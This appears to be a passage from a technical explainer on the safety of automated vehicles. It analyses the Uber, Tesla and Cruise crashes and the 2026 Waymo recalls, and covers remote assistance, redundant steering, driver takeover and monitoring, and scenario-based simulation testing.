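| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between along the next lane and static | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
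| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently |

The supervisor took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

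The sensors had detected her in plenty of time, and the system reported no faults. But the software discarded an object's tracking history every time its label changed. Without that history, it could not work out her speed across the road, so it usually treated her as static. When a label lasted long enough, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It therefore alternated between predicting that she would stay still and predicting that she would move along the lane, when she was actually crossing it.

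Uber's automated driving system never labelled the woman it struck as a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the system assumed no destination for pedestrians who were away from a crossing. To predict that they would cross, it had to rely on their measured speed, and it could do so only while their label stayed the same. The specification had this gap even though several Uber vehicle operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

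The software then suppressed braking for one second because it classed the situation as an emergency, meaning one that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, but didn't alert the supervisor. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could not prevent the crash after the pause, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

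The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of the pause's effect. When the pause began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and already slowing a little for a planned turn. Braking at 7 m/s², with deceleration building up at 20 m/s³, would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 35 km/h. With the build-up limited to 5 m/s³, as it was that night, the car would still have hit her at about 50 km/h. The car would have had to react roughly two seconds before impact to stop completely, allowing half a second to respond. At that point the software still predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane.

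The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the supervisor's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving.

Before resuming testing in December 2018, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed and could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second pause, allowed braking to build up at 20 m/s³, let the car brake hard even when this could only reduce the severity of a crash, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 identified the pedestrian 88 m away and braked in time.

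That result is useful, but the engineers already knew which crash the new software had to avoid. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, but by then it had limited testing to 25 mph (40 km/h). False alarms are rarer and less dangerous at that speed than at the 45 mph it had previously allowed, so Uber had largely not tested the trade-off that had led it to suppress braking.

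### Mountain View, 23 March 2018

The second crash involved a Level 2 system. A Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot controlling its speed and steering. Just ahead, an exit lane split off to the left. A paved wedge called a gore area separated the diverging lanes and ended at a concrete barrier. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the car moved left into the gore area and hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier, killing the driver.

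CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today’s ADAS Systems* (2020) reports that the Tesla was following another vehicle at about 65 mph (105 km/h). Autopilot began steering left towards the wedge 5.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 171 m from the crash cushion. Two seconds later it no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it began to accelerate from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. The car hit the cushion at 70.8 mph (114 km/h). The car gave no collision warning, and neither it nor the driver braked.

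About 3.5 seconds before impact, the software had regained what NTSB called a "right high-confidence lane line", according to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*. By then the car was near the middle of the wedge, and the steering was keeping it between the clear painted lines along the two edges. The cruise control had an apparently empty lane ahead. Each part was working roughly as its designers intended, although no car should have been there. The software's confidence was high because the line was real, but this did not show that the space beside it was a lane.

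Accelerating from 62 to 70.8 mph made the crash worse by raising the car's kinetic energy by about 30 percent. The car was 114 m from the cushion when it started to speed up. If it had recognised the obstacle then, it could have stopped in about 78 m, the same distance as in the fog example.

NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to the driver, who was probably distracted by a phone game and relied too much on the system. The driver's injuries were more severe because an earlier crash had crushed the cushion and the road authorities had not repaired it. GlobalSpec reported that Tesla later updated its vision software, made its hands-off warnings more immediate and added a "Driveable Space" function for collision warning and avoidance. Checking for drivable space addresses the weakness directly, because it tests whether the way ahead is clear instead of relying on the lines.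 NTSB recommended that NHTSA expand its new-car tests of collision avoidance and assess whether Autopilot's operating limits posed an unreasonable risk.

### Closed lanes and floodwater in 2026

Driverless cars in 2026 are far more capable than either of those systems, but they still make wrong decisions about unusual roads. In April, Waymo's Level 4 cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

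These explanations call for different remedies. More training images of cones may help a car that doesn't recognise a closure, but they won't help if the car recognises it and the planner still scores entering it as better than staying near another hazard. Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems and changed both parts of the software. It also made the cars slow down whenever they detect that they might be in a construction zone, which is sensible because it doesn't depend on a confident detection.

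In November, after the update, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* says the state's motor vehicle department cited three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass a police car deliberately slowing the traffic. Days later Waymo issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*), covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One again concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo said that the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries, and it was still developing a remedy.

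On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping. The error was in the car's decision, so the car would have passed a test that measured only detection. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating conditions, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood.

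Emergency scenes combine poor visibility with unusual rules. Amazon's Zoox recalled its whole fleet after one of its driverless taxis entered a smoke-covered fire scene on 20 June (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*). In July, NHTSA said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, and it asked developers for a solution (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA Calls Out Autonomous Cars For Interfering With First Responders*).

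### Separate modules or one network

The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's system had separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, and recorded what passed between them. For an assessor, the main advantage of a modular design is being able to inspect and change the data passed between modules. A tester can give the prediction module a perfect object list and see whether it still makes mistakes, or add a 20 cm position error and measure how far the chosen path moves. But good results for each module don't guarantee that the car is safe. A tracker that meets its accuracy target on average may still lose an object's history when the planner needs it.

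Passing results between modules also loses information. An object list may include a pedestrian's position and speed but not that she is looking at her phone. An *end-to-end* design avoids this by training one large network to turn sensor data into a path, usually by imitating recorded human driving. Engineers don't have to specify where pedestrians may cross, so this design can avoid the gap in Uber's rules if the training data contain enough people crossing in unexpected places.

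With an end-to-end system, the assessor loses the record of intermediate decisions, so if the car swerves, the log may hold only the input images and the chosen path. Some designs add outputs for objects and lanes, which makes the log easier to read, but the network may not use those outputs to choose its path. To check whether the car swerved because of a pedestrian, the assessor can erase the pedestrian from the recorded images and run the network again. If the path stays the same, the pedestrian probably wasn't the reason for it. Such experiments can reveal the cause of one decision, but they can't show how the network will behave in untested scenes.

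Recordings of human driving also contain few examples of recovering from steering errors, because people rarely let a car drift half a metre off course. After a small error, a network trained to imitate these drivers may reach a position that was rare in its training data, make a larger error there and drift further. Replaying recorded drives won't reveal this problem, because the recorded car stays on the human driver's course whatever the network commands. The test has to be *closed-loop*, meaning that the network's steering changes what the sensors measure next.

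*Vision-language-action models* add language to such a network. They take in sensor data and text, and produce driving actions and written explanations. Yu and colleagues built a safety case for one of them, SimLingo, a research system that drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator. They combined nine manoeuvres, such as overtaking and reversing, with passengers' instructions, and used two argument templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting suitable ones. The second template matters because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

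The structure gives an assessor something definite to test, but its nine manoeuvres cover only a small part of what a passenger might say, and the simulator results need supporting evidence from real roads. Yu and colleagues note that the written explanations help passengers understand the car and feel safer, but they are harder for an assessor to use because a plausible explanation may not be the real reason for the action. For example, the explanation may be that the car is braking for a cyclist when it would have braked for the queue of cars anyway. A developer can also test this by erasing the cyclist from the input and checking whether the car still brakes. Until the developer has run such tests, an assessor should treat the text as another output to check.

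### Checks while the car is driving

Since nobody can inspect every decision of a large network in advance, developers often add a simpler program that examines each proposed path before the car follows it. The checker can enforce limits that engineers can write down, whatever design produced the path:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration and steering rate | A violent swerve | A gentle turn into the wrong lane |
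| Position on the map | A path into a gore area or across a kerb | A path through a closure that isn't on the map |
| Free space measured by lidar or radar | A path into a barrier, whatever its label | A person who is about to step into the path |
| Safe distances, as in RSS | A lane change into too small a gap | A gap that the sensors have measured wrongly |
| Age of the data | A command based on old measurements | A recent measurement that is wrong |

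The fork shows why one check isn't enough. Turning a car by 3 degrees over one second at 100 km/h takes a sideways acceleration of only about 1.5 m/s². That is well within any sensible acceleration limit, so only the map or a free-space check could stop the car from taking the wrong branch. In a construction zone, the map can be wrong, and a strict checker would then reject the correct path between the cones. In Tempe, a check for anything solid in the lane could have responded when the woman was partly in it, about 1.5 seconds before impact. That was too late to stop but early enough to brake hard, and the check would not have depended on whether the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object.

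A checker also needs a fallback when it rejects a path. In every cycle, the planner can calculate a second path that brings the car to a stop, so that a checked alternative is always ready. The protection is still limited if the checker uses the same object list as the planner, because it will approve a path through a pedestrian missing from that list. A checker with its own sensor data and simpler software is less likely to make the same mistake, but the developer must then decide, as Uber did, how readily the car should brake when an alarm may be false.

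## Keeping the car safe after a fault or a takeover request

A fallback path is useful only if the car can still steer along it. If part of the steering breaks, or the system reaches the limits of its operating conditions, the remaining hardware or a human has to keep the car under control until it stops.

### Power steering and steer-by-wire

Most new cars have electric power steering. A shaft connects the steering wheel to the rack, a bar that pushes the front wheels left or right. A sensor measures how hard the driver twists the shaft, and an electric motor adds force. In automated driving, software sends the motor a target wheel angle and the motor supplies all the force. If the motor stops, a driver can still steer by hand, but the steering becomes heavy.

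Steer-by-wire has no working shaft between the steering wheel and the rack. Sensors read the steering wheel, a motor on the rack turns the road wheels, and another motor gives the driver some feel of the road. Designers can then fold the steering wheel away or leave it out, but the driver can no longer turn the road wheels by hand if the rack motor fails. Losing this backup hardly matters in an empty taxi, because nobody is there to steer.

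After a fault, a fail-safe steering motor switches itself off, so a driver must be ready to steer. A fail-operational motor lets the car complete its manoeuvre. *Fail-degraded* steering is between the two and keeps working with less force or at lower speeds. The same design can be fail-operational on a motorway but only fail-degraded in a car park, where turning the wheels takes more force.

### One fault in a duplicated steering system

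A common way to duplicate steering is to put two sets of copper windings in one motor. Each set has its own controller, angle sensor, data connection and power supply, so the motor has two channels, A and B, that normally share the work.

Suppose the car is rounding the bend of 200 m radius at 80 km/h when a transistor in channel A short-circuits. The channel stops helping to turn the motor, and current circulating in its windings resists the motor's rotation. Controller A detects that the current doesn't match its command and opens switches that disconnect the windings. Controller B then increases its own current. If this takes 20 milliseconds, the car strays less than a millimetre from its path, even if the wheels return to centre as soon as the fault occurs.

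Suppose both channels together can push the rack with 12 kilonewtons, and channel B alone can supply 6. The bend requires 3, and turning the wheels at a standstill requires 10. With only channel B, the car can finish the bend and pull over, but it can't manoeuvre into a tight parking space. The steering therefore has to report its reduced force to the planner, which may otherwise choose a stopping place the car can't reach.

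Sensor faults can be harder to resolve. If one sensor measures a wheel angle of 0.8 degrees and the other 2.0 degrees, comparing them shows only that one is wrong. A gyroscope can help identify which one by measuring how fast the car is turning. At 80 km/h, ignoring tyre slip, a car with a 2.9 m wheelbase turns at about 6 degrees per second with a wheel angle of 0.8 degrees and 15 degrees per second with an angle of 2.0 degrees. This check can be misleading on ice, where the car turns less than its wheel angle implies.

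### How a shared cause defeats the backup

Suppose each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

(1 ÷ 100,000)² = 1 in 10 billion

Now suppose that 1 percent of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as water in a shared housing. The chance of losing both is then at least:

(1 ÷ 100,000) × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million

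A fleet of 4,000 cars, each in use 11 hours a day, drives about 16 million hours a year. If the two steering channels failed independently, one car in the fleet would lose all steering about once in 600 years. With the shared cause, this would happen more than once a year. That failure rate is also ten times the usual hardware target for ASIL D, the strictest level in ISO 26262. A third identical channel in the same housing would hardly help, because the water would disable it too.

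Hidden faults also weaken the backup. If a failure in channel B is only detected at a service every 1,000 hours, it goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average. The chance in any given hour that B has already failed and A then fails is about 1 in 20 million. Testing both channels at every start finds most such faults within a day.

Engineers can reduce shared causes of failure by separating the cables, fuses and housings, and by using different software in each controller. Motional describes its steering and braking paths as "diverse" as well as redundant. A car can also turn slightly by braking harder on one side, which doesn't depend on the steering motor. Different designs are less likely to fail together, but the developer has to verify each of them.

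### Choosing where and how to stop

How far a car should drive after a fault depends on how serious the fault is. Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, used a scale of five degraded states. A car finished its shift if the fault was harmless. If a safety system had a tolerable fault, the car completed its trip under stricter limits and returned to the depot. More serious faults made it pull over, or slow down gradually while a backup system steered it away from junctions. If the main driving system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

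Each response can be wrong in some circumstances:

| Response | When it can help | When it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with limits | The fault is understood and the remaining parts are enough | The cause may spread, as when water has reached one steering controller |
| Pull over | The car can steer and detect what is beside it | Someone may be under or beside the car after a collision |
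| Stop in the lane | The car can no longer steer reliably | The car is on a railway crossing or just beyond the crest of a fast road |
| Ask for remote assistance | The car is stationary in a safe place and its software is unsure | The danger will arrive before an answer can |

Driving on after a steering fault can be safer than stopping immediately. If channel A fails and channel B fails once in 100,000 hours, a ten-minute drive on channel B alone has about a 1 in 600,000 chance of ending in a total loss of steering. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is probably more dangerous. But if water disabled channel A, channel B may fail within minutes, so the car should stop at the first safe place.

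Cruise's scale ranked cars by how well they could still drive, but safety also depends on detecting what is around the car. The car in Cruise's worst crash was able to drag a woman along the road because it had no relevant fault and could still drive normally.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan moved off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman entered the crosswalk beyond the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

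Cruise published two investigations that it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the Cruise car is accelerating through 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane; the car has reached 22 km/h |
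| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.2 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | It detects that its wheels are turning at different rates and begins to stop |
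| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h |

Exponent traced the second movement to the software misidentifying where the car had hit the woman. The software located the impact using the last tracked position of the object. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used for this could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. It treated side impacts as less severe than frontal ones and therefore commanded the car to pull over instead of staying where it was.

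The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find another. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because her body was affecting how its wheels turned. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 m.

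It is less clear whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her. Koopman cites a calculation in Exponent's report that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. At 30 km/h and with braking of 8 m/s², a car stops in a little over 4 m, so it would have had about 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. According to Exponent's summary, the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating while she was crossing its lane, which left it less time to react.

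The dragging was much easier to avoid. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on, whereas the Cruise car waited 0.05 seconds. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and suggests that criticism of stranded Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make its cars clear the lane quickly. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise did.

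By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise staff met regulators that day and played, or tried to play, the full video without mentioning the dragging. Connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intentionally misled them. It relied on Cruise's documents and interviews with its staff, and did not interview the regulators.

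California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November because it could make a car pull over after a collision when the car should stay still. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The response to a later crash in Santa Monica was more cautious. The NTSB reports that a Waymo car hit a child, stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote worker called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. This case was easier because the child had got up and walked to the side of the road with minor injuries.

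### What remote staff can and cannot do

Remote staff usually advise a car without driving it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes workers who respond to requests from the software but do not watch each car continuously. The software can reject their advice. About 70 workers were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialist team in the United States could move a stopped car.

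Communication delay is one reason for this division of work. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. With the longer delay, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 7 m while the signals go both ways, plus the distance it covers while the worker thinks. A remote worker is therefore too slow to steer around someone who steps into the road, but fast enough to tell a stationary car whether it may pass a fallen branch.

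The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares seven companies. Tesla said its staff could drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). None of the seven would disclose how often staff help the cars, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on them. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, said its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate them. If nobody answers a lorry's request for help, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the motorway.

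Advice from remote workers can also make a car less safe. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and asked whether the bus had "active signals". According to the NTSB, a remote worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were extended. Companies told Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but software asks for help when it is unsure, so it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Markey's office asks whether the worker had an American driving licence. The worker was in the US, so the longer delay to Waymo's overseas centres was not a factor.

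### When a city loses power

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some cars waited at junctions for answers.

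Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 workers each need 30 seconds per question, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 50 questions arrive each minute, only a quarter more than the staff can handle, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour, and a new question takes seven and a half minutes to reach a worker.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including some caused by ordinary congestion. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

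San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA, says that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is probably the number of stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a blackout area so its cars send fewer of them. These changes address dark traffic lights, but an earthquake could trigger thousands of different requests and block roads. Stopped cars may also block one another. Stanford CIS notes that remote staff may have to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi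 Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for regulating how companies use remote assistance.

Waymo blamed the backlog, but a blackout can also break the connection between cars and staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that this one disrupted mobile networks. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside, if they can't contact staff in time. This is sensible for one car, but if hundreds do it at once, they may block routes that ambulances need, so the developer has to test the fallback for the whole fleet as well as for each car.

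### Giving a driver time to take over

If a Level 3 driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) normally allows the stopping manoeuvre to start no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, the car covers 361 m in that time. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the usual limit for this manoeuvre, it needs another:

36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 m

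The car therefore travels 524 m in total from the request to standstill. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. The system must request a takeover for an unexpected event as soon as it detects the event, but its sensors are unlikely to detect an obstacle half a kilometre ahead. It therefore has to deal with an obstacle itself, by braking hard if necessary, while the driver is still getting ready to take over.

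After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the system may start its stopping manoeuvre immediately. It must not drive off again after that manoeuvre without input from the driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) summarises later changes to the rules, which concern restarts and lane changes, and lists no change to the 10-second period.

Most drivers can take the wheel within ten seconds, but some take longer. In a simulator experiment published in 2017, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to take over at 70 mph (113 km/h) with no urgent danger. The median time was 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading, but the slowest responses took more than 20 seconds in both conditions. By comparison, Exponent cites research that most attentive drivers react within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard directly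 ahead.

Zhang and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies and found that drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are holding a phone. But a fast response isn't necessarily a good one. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. Someone who grabs the wheel after two seconds may therefore swerve or fail to notice a car in the next lane. Simulators let researchers repeat the same request safely, but participants know that they can't get hurt and that a test is coming, unlike someone who has been watching a film for an hour on a real motorway.

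### Inattention, mode confusion and driver monitoring

A Level 2 system may give no warning before it makes a mistake, so the driver has to notice the danger without a takeover request. UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance leaves responsibility with the driver, but it is easy to look away when a system steers well for hundreds of kilometres, as the driver in the Mountain View crash probably did.

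Drivers can also misunderstand what the car is doing, which researchers call *mode confusion*. For example, if a driver switches off the automatic steering by brushing the wheel but cruise control stays on, the car keeps its speed and the driver may think it is still steering. In a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3, a driver may also keep watching a film after the car has changed to Level 2, which requires supervision. Regulation No. 157 reduces the risk of mode confusion by requiring the system to make sure that the driver has control of the steering when switching it off. It also requires the car's own screens to stop showing films when a takeover request begins, but the car can't stop a film on the driver's phone.

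A monitoring system can check for hands on the wheel with a touch or force sensor, or use an infrared camera to follow the driver's head and eyes. A driver can easily defeat a force sensor with a weight, and the sensor may not detect a hand resting lightly on the wheel. Cameras provide better evidence, but sunglasses can hide the eyes, and a driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else.

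At Level 3, a driver can be unavailable for much longer than the 10-second takeover limit before the car begins to stop. Regulation No. 157 requires at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Without them, the system must warn the driver, and if the warning has no effect for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. With the 10 seconds allowed for the takeover, a driver who falls asleep just after giving the required signs could be asleep for 55 seconds before the stopping manoeuvre starts. At 130 km/h, the car covers almost 2 km in that time. This is tolerable only because the system is still driving, whereas at Level 2 the same delay could leave nobody watching the road.

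Evidence from real roads suggests that warnings change drivers' behaviour but don't necessarily restore their attention. In 2024 the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US reported on 14 people who triggered 3,858 attention warnings while using Tesla's Autopilot for about 12,000 miles (19,000 km). Over time they let fewer warnings escalate, but they also looked away and did other things more often around the time of a warning. They had learned when they would have to respond, which doesn't help when the car makes a mistake without a warning.

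The institute also rated the safeguards of 14 driver assistance systems that year, including how well they monitored drivers and what they did if a driver failed to respond. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. Most of the systems therefore lacked good protection against driver inattention, even though their safety depends on an attentive driver. The ratings are based on the design of the safeguards, not on crash data, so they can't show how many injuries better monitoring would prevent.

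## Testing with scenarios, simulation and test tracks

On a closed track, an engineer can disconnect half of a car's steering motor to find out whether the car still steers. But track testing is too slow for trying thousands of different ways other vehicles might cut in, and testing whether the car stops for a child would be unsafe on a public road. Developers therefore combine several kinds of test.

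### What each method can show

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of documents and processes | Whether the developer looked for hazards and followed up on them | How the car actually drives |
| Simulation | How the software responds to thousands of variations, including crashes | Anything the simulator models wrongly or leaves out |
| Test track | How real sensors, brakes and steering behave in a situation that testers can repeat | How often that situation occurs, and how the car copes with ordinary traffic |
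| Supervised driving on public roads | Surprises that nobody put on a list | Most rare dangers, because few turn up and the supervisor steps in |

According to the French government document *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (DGITM, 2023), a UN working group built its approach to automated driving around the same four methods.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, defines several kinds of test that mix real and simulated parts. In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving code runs on an ordinary computer in a simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds a real part, such as the steering controller, and feeds it simulated signals. It can reveal that the controller responds 50 milliseconds late, which software-in-the-loop testing cannot. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing,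 a real car drives on a track or a test bench among virtual traffic.

At Level 2, the test also has to include a driver, so developers put people in driving simulators. United Nations Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, has annexes on physical tests and on the credibility of simulators.

### One cut-in, from a sentence to a single run

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines scenarios at three levels of detail. A *functional scenario* is a description in words, such as "a slower car in the next lane cuts in ahead of the automated car". Experts can discuss it, but a computer can't run it. A *logical scenario* replaces the words with parameters, each with a range of values. It may also include probabilities and conditions, for example that the other car must be slower. A *concrete scenario* has a single value for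 every parameter.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 40 to 60 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 20 to 50 km/h, and slower than the automated car | 30 km/h |
| Gap when the other car crosses the lane line | 5 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.3 to 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Braking that the road surface allows | 4 to 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

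*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains that the developer has to add a pass/fail criterion to turn a concrete scenario into a test. In this scenario, the car passes if it stays in its lane and doesn't touch the other car. This criterion is fair because a careful-driver model would avoid the crash.

The gap closes at 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s. If the automated car responds in 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by:

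8.3 × 0.5 + 8.3² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 4.2 + 5.8 = 10 m

The cars stay at least 10 m apart, so the test is passed. If the initial gap were 5 m, a crash would be unavoidable and the developer would need another criterion, such as a maximum impact speed. The EU rules require tests where a crash can be avoided and tests where it cannot. In some tests, the vehicle cutting in must also be a motorcycle or a bicycle, where suitable test targets exist.

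### Where scenarios come from

Crash records, like those from Chandler that Waymo's researchers used, are a source of situations that have already hurt people, though they mostly show human mistakes.

Traffic recordings include ordinary driving and near misses, which crash databases leave out. CCAT (2023), a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, reports that the university collects such data from sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers match each recorded event to a logical scenario. If none fits, they create a new one, so recordings can also reveal gaps in the scenario catalogue.

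Experts can describe situations too rare to appear in either source. The EU rules include a list of events and suitable responses. If an oncoming vehicle strays into the car's lane, for example, the car may slow down, stop, or move over within its lane or out of it. A developer must not limit the parameters of critical scenarios to values already found in databases.

Finally, software can generate scenarios by searching for situations in which the car fails. In one such search, described below, three simulated cars boxed the automated car in until it crashed. Testers need to check that generated scenarios are realistic, because a search that rewards only crashes may produce traffic in which no driver could avoid a crash.

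### Why nobody can test every combination

The table above has five parameters, and a realistic cut-in might have ten, including the curve of the road, the height of the sun and the size of the other vehicle. With ten values for each, testing every combination would take ten billion runs. At 20 seconds a run, 1,000 computers simulating in real time would need more than six years to test one version of the software in this one functional scenario.

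A grid of ten evenly spaced gaps from 5 to 60 m would still miss a failure that occurs only between 12 and 16 m, because it would test gaps about 6 m apart, at 5, 11, 17 m and so on.

Testing every *pair* of values at least once takes fewer runs than testing every full combination. Ten parameters with ten values each form 45 pairs of parameters, each with 100 combinations of values, or 4,500 in all. Each run covers 45 of these, so at least 100 runs are needed, and ordinary algorithms find a suitable set of fewer than 200. This set catches a failure that occurs whenever low sun and a white lorry are combined. But there are 120,000 combinations of three values, and 200 runs can cover at most a fifth of them, so the set will probably miss a failure that occurs only when there is also a bend. Menzel and colleagues point out that such methods select tests systematically but don't establish how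 much coverage is enough.

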